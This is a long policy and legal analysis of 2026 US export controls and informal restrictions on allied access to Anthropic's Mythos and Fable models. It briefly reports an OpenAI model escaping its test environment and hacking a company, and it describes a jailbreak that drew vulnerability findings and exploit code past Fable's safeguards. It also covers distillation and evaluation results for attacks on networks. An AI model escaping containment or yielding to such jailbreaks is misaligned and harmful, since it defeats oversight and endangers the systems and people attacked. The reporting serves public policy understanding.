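The White House finished the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying on 3 August that it was complete by the deadline. But the administration decided not to publish it. It showed the text to selected companies at an early August meeting and did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

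Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes leaked details of the 30-day review. Developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, the most important question for allies. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

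Because of this secrecy, an ally cannot find out what it would have to do to qualify. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that no public criteria exist for trusted partners, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu wants a federal standards body to publish criteria based on what an applicant does.

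Critics doubted that the framework was voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cited a source familiar with the discussions who said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

### The UK AI Security Institute loses and regains early access

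The United Kingdom had the most to lose of any ally from informal control because its early access depended entirely on voluntary agreements with the companies. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

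Later that month Politico offered an explanation, reporting that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, a senior US official said that the White House wanted to check first that US systems were secure, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Because officials from both governments confirmed this request, the evidence for it is better than for the spring objection to sharing Mythos with foreign governments.

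It is less certain that the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, because none of these reports dates the request and Anthropic did not give UK AISI a reason. However, Anthropic had announced the model in nearly the same wording as in June. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek version of the Politico story, quotes the company as coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. If Anthropic had kept the model from UK AISI purely out of caution, it would have had no need to coordinate with the government, and it had trusted the same institute with Mythos Preview before its launch.

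The official's claim about "every new frontier model" also needs qualification. De Zoete wrote in the letter that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, around the time it missed Mythos 5.1. If the policy was to keep new models from the British until they were public, officials did not apply it to Astra. The policy makes more sense as one of giving the US government access first and partners access afterward. The executive order sets out the same sequence, with up to 30 days for the government before "other trusted partners" get the model. US testers may have finished with Astra in time for the British to test it too, though no published account confirms this.

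On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to Reuters' summary in the Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, as NDTV Profit reported in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

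Britain's restored early access has lasted so far. UK AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, Help Net Security reported. No law changed between September and November. The British lost early access and regained it, apparently because officials made a request and then withdrew it.

### How much Washington decided

Anthropic also had a say in which allies got Mythos, and it would have restricted the model without Washington's involvement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* notes that the company limited Mythos because of its advanced abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Most people in every country, including the United States, would therefore still have had to use Fable if the White House had taken no interest. Anthropic also seems to have chosen Glasswing's members itself. No report describes an official adding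 a name to the list, although officials may have had a larger role in choosing who got GPT-5.6.

Washington's influence shows in the difference between Anthropic's plans and what happened. The spring expansion came about five weeks after the White House opposed a smaller one. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about two months after the export controls ended, though the EU's own procedures may account for part of that delay. UK AISI waited about six weeks for the administration to drop its request. These were delays rather than permanent refusals, but Anthropic released a new Mythos every two or three months in the second half of the year. An ally that faces such a delay with each version will usually be working with the previous one, as ENISA was in September.

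Washington could hold up an ally's access, and Anthropic generally let it do so. The October reversal was the closest Washington came to a decision about a particular ally. Even then, the administration was only withdrawing its own objection, and the companies still had to agree to the tests.

The White House insisted that the companies were free to refuse, but they complied, probably in part because they agreed. Anthropic had warned about Mythos before any official did, and OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the export order. Both companies also wanted good relations with a government that was their customer as well as their regulator. But after 12 June they knew that the Commerce Department could respond to an objection with a binding order that took effect immediately.

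## The export order of 12 June 2026 and its legal basis

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was what lawyers call an is-informed letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. BIS uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first making a rule for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

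### The three letters

From that evening Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a "foreign person" on American soil. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a repost of a trade-press account, reports that the requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew the letter, and that a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties.

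Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in the letter. Officials had told Anthropic only verbally about the concern, which involved a reported jailbreak of Fable.

The order was slightly narrower than the phrase "any foreign national" in Anthropic's announcement, because the regulations do not count US citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. It still covered Anthropic's engineers on work visas. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

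By midnight Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. But the shutdown showed that a model running only on servers its maker controls does have a chokepoint. Anthropic could use it to cut off all its customers within hours, but could not cut off only the foreign ones.

Lutnick partially released Mythos 5 on 26 June in a second letter. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that the 100 or more approved US institutions included government agencies and large companies. According to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter exempted these institutions, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left Fable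 under the licence requirement.

The third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. According to The Indian Express (2026), which quotes from the text seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases "for Mythos, Fable, and future models". In its own announcement, Anthropic similarly promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it built in response, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.

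The undertaking on future models matters most to allies because it applied to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The June order could not have applied to them without a new letter, since an is-informed letter covers only the items it names. The published extracts do not explain what "work diligently" on a release would require if Anthropic and the government disagreed.

### The two legal grounds

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June. Lawyers could then compare it with the two provisions Lutnick had cited, one in a statute and one in a regulation.

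The relevant provision is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of certain emerging technologies. It expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which fits an is-informed letter.

However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the President to lead a process, with a period for public notice and comment, in which several departments identify the emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither Harvard Law Review nor Mayer Brown mentions such a process for AI models, and the three days between the launch and the letter were far too few for one.

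The same section also requires the Secretary, in deciding how strict a control should be, to consider which countries already face US export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A licence is compulsory only for countries under a US embargo. The Secretary of State must also propose adding the technology to the control lists that the United States maintains jointly with other countries. Congress seems to have intended a control that distinguished between countries and that allies would eventually adopt themselves.

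Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under ECRA. The text, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with certain countries' military intelligence services, or in work on military equipment that supports those services.

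The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries in two groups that face the heaviest US restrictions. Its list of intelligence services covers these six countries and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. None of the ten is a NATO member.

Commerce could cover citizens of NATO countries only by citing the risk of *diversion*. BIS may require a licence for an export to the Netherlands if it thinks Russian military intelligence is likely to get the item from there, and it need not show that the first recipient is a Russian spy. Such a risk is plausible for a powerful hacking tool, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives it some factual support. But nobody has explained how the risk could be unacceptable for every foreign person in the world, including a British official whose government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.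 Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement.

The choice of section 744.22 also meant that BIS would review licence applications with a "presumption of denial". A Dutch bank that applied for Mythos 5 would have faced the same presumption as the Russian army.

### Whether using a model is an export

The government's legal case needs three propositions to be true:

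1. Mythos and Fable are items that the EAR cover.
2. Anthropic exports or releases such an item when it lets a foreign person use the model over the internet.
3. BIS may impose the licence requirement by writing to one company.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly every item in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the main exceptions as published material and information that does not count as "technology". Technology means, roughly, information required to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, fit this definition fairly well, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls. But Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code, and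 that the letter does not identify the other items for which Mythos would be required.

An essay in Harvard Law Review suggests that the exception for published software might have covered Fable, because so many people could use it. This seems weak, and it fits poorly with the essay's main argument that Fable's users never receive the model. If Anthropic gave nobody a copy, it is hard to see how it published one. The case for the exception would be weaker still for Mythos 5, which only a few vetted organisations could use.

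The Secretary may not use section 4817, the first of Lutnick's grounds, against any technology described in the sanctions provision that protects "informational materials." The essay describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack, which is not quite right for this ground. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the first ground would fail and Commerce would have to rely on section 744.22 alone.

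The case is weakest on the second proposition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Under the bureau's *Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A Mythos user types a request and gets an answer, but cannot see the weights or the source code, which stay on the server.

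The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies for years that services of this kind were not exports. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it found that a company renting out computing power over the internet ships nothing to its customers, and so does not need to ask their nationality. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. Both opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and, according to Mayer Brown, companies relied on them widely.

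Commerce can reasonably reply that the regulations limit how far anyone may rely on an advisory opinion to settle what the EAR cover, and that BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The facts here differ because the customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs on someone else's machines, whereas Mythos can supply expertise that its user lacks, which is closer to consulting. BIS also wrote in 2014 that "there may be export of technology" even though no software changed hands.

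Rozenshtein develops this last point into the best argument for the government. If Mythos writes a working exploit for someone abroad, the exploit might be controlled technology, because it is information that helps someone build or use a cyberattack tool, and Anthropic has plainly sent it. But this argument supports a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, including Fable's help with a recipe or a tax form. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

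Another possible reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the model itself. Harvard Law Review counters that skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version, but BIS still excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. This comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

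Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The inference is sensible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubt about what existing law covers.

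The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a tool better suited to controlling a service. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, its January 2021 rule, required licences for certain activities by Americans that support foreign military intelligence, even when the EAR do not cover the item involved. Using this rule would have avoided the argument about what counts as an export. But it would have applied only to support for the listed intelligence services, so it could not have kept Mythos from a German bank.

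The third proposition is much stronger. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to inform a company "individually by specific notice", and Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used is-informed letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was required. He seems to be right about section 744.22, which doesn't mention one. But his answer is awkward for the statutory ground, because the power to write letters under section 4817 depends on a process involving other departments.

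No court appears to have settled these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later. Under the older law, Commerce probably could control which foreign engineers worked with Anthropic's weights, but it was much more doubtful that it could stop an allied government from using the finished model over the internet.

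### A Briton in San Francisco, a Dutchwoman in Rotterdam and an American in Ankara

A British engineer working on Mythos at Anthropic's San Francisco offices was unaffected by the order if she had a green card, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents. The order's legal basis was firmest if she was on a work visa and handled the weights, because showing them to her was probably a release of technology and therefore a deemed export to the United Kingdom. Her job title would not decide whether a deemed export had occurred. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises a 2011 BIS opinion that a foreigner who maintains a company's servers does not receive the customer data stored on them just by doing that work, although access to other controlled technology still counts. The letter of 26 June let the engineer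 on a work visa return to Mythos 5, but not yet to Fable.

A Dutch engineer in Rotterdam might work for a Dutch company that belongs to Project Glasswing. Her use of Mythos cannot be a deemed export, because she is outside the United States. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic transmits something controlled to the Netherlands when it answers her, and under the 2014 opinion that could be at most the technology in the answer. The legal case for blocking her is much weaker than the case for blocking the Briton, yet of the two only she would have stayed locked out after 26 June, because her employer is not an American organisation. The exemption for foreign employees would apparently have covered her if she had worked for the Rotterdam office of an approved American company.

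If the Dutch company lawfully held controlled technology and showed it to a Turkish employee, that could count as a deemed reexport to Turkey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not deemed reexports* allows such sharing under certain conditions, but only if the company was authorised to receive the technology, which it was not under the June order.

It is unclear whether the order covered a US citizen working in Ankara. Anthropic described it as applying to foreign nationals, so he could have kept his access if the company had been able to verify who he was. But Harvard Law Review reports that the letter also covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, which depends on where the model goes, regardless of who receives it. That restriction would require a licence for both the American and a Turkish colleague if answering a prompt from Ankara counts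 as sending Mythos to Turkey, and would apply to neither of them if it doesn't. Working at the US embassy would not make his use domestic, because guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security treats shipments to an embassy as exports to the host country. He would probably need the exception for the US government's own exports.

In practice the shutdown kept all three of them from both models for the first two weeks.

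### The missing tier for allies

Whether an exporter needs a licence generally depends on the destination, so export law usually treats the Netherlands differently from China. Exceptions also make many exports to friendly countries easier. One of them, License Exception GOV, covers some exports to "cooperating governments", and BIS's guidance gives France as an example. An export to the French embassy in Belarus would not qualify, however, because of the country group Belarus is in. Section 744.22 removes nearly all such exceptions, leaving only the part of GOV that serves the US government itself. This makes sense for exports that might reach Russian military intelligence, but when Lutnick applied the section to the whole world, allied governments lost the exceptions they would normally have had.

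The Biden administration had tried a more selective approach to AI. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on the control list and capped exports of advanced chips country by country. Restrictions were much lighter for 18 close allies and partners, including 12 NATO members. Most of the alliance's eastern members were left out, which caused resentment. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it.

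Harvard Law Review points out that the rule would have created a control-list category for model weights, and without it Commerce had no obvious entry for Mythos a year after that decision. The rule would not have covered everything in the June order, since it controlled copies of the weights and did not address whether a model itself was technology. But it would have given Commerce a published list of allies to start from.

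The order of 12 June had no such list. That may have made little practical difference for Fable, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were Canadian or American. Mythos 5 was different, because Anthropic knew exactly which organisations had it. The letter of 26 June showed that Commerce could exempt known organisations, but it chose American ones, and the cyber agencies of NATO allies still needed a licence. HEAL Security reports that the European Commission had already warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

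### Proposals for a power written into law

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Duncan (2026) reported their demands in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, contains twelve questions. Among other things, the members asked whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies (they cited the wrong paragraph for it), what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and who in the administration would decide when access could return. None of the questions was about allies. The members asked for a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial release.

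At the July hearing, Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that he presented the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. But when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This is the clearest public statement by an official that the June order was also meant to influence later releases. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, had warned in June that a series of individual actions was likely to start working like a rule before anyone had written one.

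Allies' access first came up in Congress on 3 August, when five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The senators asked for a statutory framework and asked what the administration would do to avoid disrupting access for "allied and partner-nation users". They also asked about changes to models that officials had requested informally while threatening export controls, and what legal authority the officials had for this. They argued mainly that customers who could not count on American models might turn to Chinese ones.

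In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for much the same thing days earlier in a June essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, which called for a power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block risky training. A power to block training would apply before there was a finished model for an ally to request. It would also apply to a model as a whole, so it would not by itself settle which countries could use a model that the government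 had allowed.

Other proposals dealt with narrower problems. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked a company. According to CyberScoop, the bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order AI companies to build in a way to slow or shut down their systems. The bill addresses models that get out of control, not which countries' customers may use them. Mayer Brown suggested a smaller step that needs no new law. BIS would publish a temporary entry on its control list with technical thresholds, so that developers could at least see which models worried the government.

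The Remote Access Security Act would change the position of allies most directly. In a coalition letter of 17 June, FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, urged Congress to use the bill to restrict China's remote access to American computing power. But Mayer Brown describes the bill as authorising BIS to regulate remote access to items under the EAR in general. If Congress passed it in that form, the best legal objection to the June order would largely disappear for users in allied countries as well as in China.

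## The security case for serving the United States first

The senior official who defended ONCD's request about UK AISI gave one reason for it, the security of US systems. No official has published a fuller argument for making allies wait, but it would probably run like this:

1. Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts.
2. US systems contain flaws that it would find.
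3. Every further holder makes it more likely that someone will steal access to the model, leak its findings or use it for spying.
4. US agencies should therefore test each new model and fix what it finds before allies receive it.

The conclusion also requires that agencies can fix enough during the head start to justify leaving allies without the model in the meantime.

### How good Mythos is

The best early evidence from outside Anthropic is UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

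AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further.

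The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone gave it access to the network. Preview failed a separate simulation involving industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial ones.

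By May a newer version of Preview had completed both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, but both Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

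The evidence that Mythos is much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Preview did better than earlier tools.

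Later versions improved at finding flaws too, but so did Anthropic's public models. In the rediscovery test reported by Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found only about 150 more of the 1,829 known flaws than Opus 5.5 did. Known flaws are an imperfect test because a model's training data may have included information about some of them. Unpublished flaws are a better guide, and one unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

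Mythos's skill is therefore well established for exploits, which matter most to an attacker. There is less evidence for the comparison with human experts. Anthropic made that comparison at the April launch, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Preview as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours but did not measure this in a contest.

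### Flaws in American systems

The most dramatic evidence is the government test on classified systems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press report, relies on one anonymous official, who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together and that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. That did not mean it had exploited them in that time.

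At a hearing on 11 June, the day before the export order, Senator Mark Warner had made the stronger claim that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that Warner heard this directly from General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

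Two people with access to secret information agree that Mythos found something quickly, but they disagree about whether it broke in. The anonymous official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific about what the model did, and Warner was repeating someone else's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that this was an authorised exercise. Neither the official nor Warner revealed how serious the flaws were, or whether Mythos started with access that an outside attacker would lack.

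There is evidence of flaws in US systems apart from this test. Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and government agencies use those products too. Anthropic reported in May that Glasswing's first partners had found at least 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet company, found 400 of these, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

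Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times greater, because only some partners had answered its survey.

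That number is hard to use as a measure of danger. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that it comes from 33 reports and that the organisations classified their findings differently. The count does not separate flaws that only Mythos could have found from those that a cheaper model would have caught. It is also a poor guide to how much safer anyone became. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the patches released so far at over 9,300, about 7% of the total. That figure is a minimum because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

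All of this supports the claim that American systems have flaws worth fixing quickly, but it applies to German or Polish systems too, since they run largely the same software.

### What could go wrong with another holder

Mythos runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so a thief who broke into a Dutch ministry would not find a copy of the model there. But the thief might find a login that worked until Anthropic noticed, or the ministry's list of unpatched flaws. The list could be more valuable, because an attacker could use the flaws on it without further help from Mythos. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, raised this worry two days after the launch in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026). He said Glasswing's partners were creating a database that states and other attackers would want, and called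 it "a big target."

The one known breach happened on launch day, when the main partners were all American. It is a good reason to limit how many organisations have access and to check their security, but it is not evidence that an ally's agency is riskier than an American company. Each of the 100 or more US organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June also added some risk.

The biggest difference between a foreign government and an American company is the risk of spying. An allied intelligence service might use Mythos to find a flaw in American software and keep it for its own use. US agencies have tested Mythos for espionage, so officials have reason to expect other governments to want to do the same. Anthropic's monitoring might not prevent this, because a service could study a common operating system on its own computers, and its requests would look much like a defender's.

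China is the larger worry. In its April announcement, Anthropic named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. The Next Web reported that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the military to adopt AI faster and shield models from China. Even a loyal ally could help China by accident. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that state-sponsored attackers had spent years gaining footholds in critical systems. If an attacker was already inside an ally's network, any records of flaws found by Mythos and stored there could be exposed.

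A stolen Mythos account could also help a competitor copy the model through distillation, and it would yield answers that Fable's classifiers block. Anthropic believes that distillation of its models already happens on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security. The company says its newest protections cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

The United States seems to have a lead to protect. Booz Allen, which took part in Glasswing, said in Anthropic's November announcement for public bodies that finding vulnerabilities "remains a clear U.S. advantage over other global models". The company sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. If it is right, careless sharing could weaken that advantage.

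The administration can also argue that a delay is easier to undo than a leak, because officials can give an ally access later but cannot recall an exploit that Chinese intelligence has obtained. A successful attack on American classified systems might also expose secrets that allies have shared with Washington, so allies have some interest in the United States fixing those systems first.

### The Amazon report

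The only evidence known to have prompted a formal restriction came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the export order after it learned of these findings.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed routine defensive work, not the abilities that distinguish Mythos. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also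 interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts held a similar view. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. In their letter, which SecurityWeek quotes, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They thought it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason while adversaries were advancing.

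Fable had been on sale for only three days, and officials could not have known at once how far the technique would go. Anthropic says that no model is likely to be fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it still had experts looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The government may also have had intelligence that it could not share. A few days' pause to investigate would have been reasonable.

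A ban on foreigners is much harder to justify from the Amazon report. An American criminal could have used the same technique. The report was also about Fable, whereas the vetted users of Mythos 5 had much less need of a jailbreak. Since a Chinese model gave the same results, keeping Fable from Europeans could not have kept those results from China.

The specialists' argument also weakens the allies' case for access. If Mythos is not uniquely good, an ally loses less by waiting for it and can do much of the work with other models. Washington had little reason to withhold Mythos, and allies had little reason to ask for it, unless they believed it was unusually powerful.

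### The case for early allied access

Helen Popp, the Estonian cyber ambassador, made the basic argument to Politico before the summit. She said any capability that adversaries can get is also available to allies, provided the allies move first.

Making allies wait can also hurt the United States. American forces in Europe depend on allied ports, railways and power grids, and they exchange information with allies over shared networks. An attacker who cannot get into a well-patched American system may get in through a partner's. The Next Web noted that NATO members have pledged 1.5% of GDP to protecting critical infrastructure. They were therefore being asked to spend more on defending these systems while they waited for one of the best tools for defending them.

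The Next Web also mentions a "rare" Five Eyes warning about AI-enabled cyber threats. It attributes the warning to Washington's back-and-forth over access, although the new models' abilities seem a likelier cause. Since the United States is a Five Eyes member, the warning suggests that Washington recognised the threat to its closest allies as well as to itself. But the export order gave those allies no advance notice, and IBTimes UK reports that it surprised the other four members' governments.

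How long everyone has to prepare depends on how soon rival models match Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools to prepare.

The earliest date in that forecast, the beginning of December, has only just passed. At least one American rival got close much sooner, since the White House was concerned in June that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. There is less evidence that foreign competitors have caught up, and Booz Allen's research suggests they haven't. So the forecast looks right about American companies, but it isn't clear that "many" companies had unprotected models of this class by early December.

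A slower foreign competitor gives allies more time before they face Mythos-level attacks, which makes a wait of a few weeks less dangerous. But the preparation Anthropic had in mind takes far longer than a few weeks, and a late start will delay its completion.

### How long a head start would have to be

Finding flaws with Mythos Preview takes little time. According to Anthropic, one Booz Allen analyst used it to review eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days, when a larger team would otherwise have needed several months.

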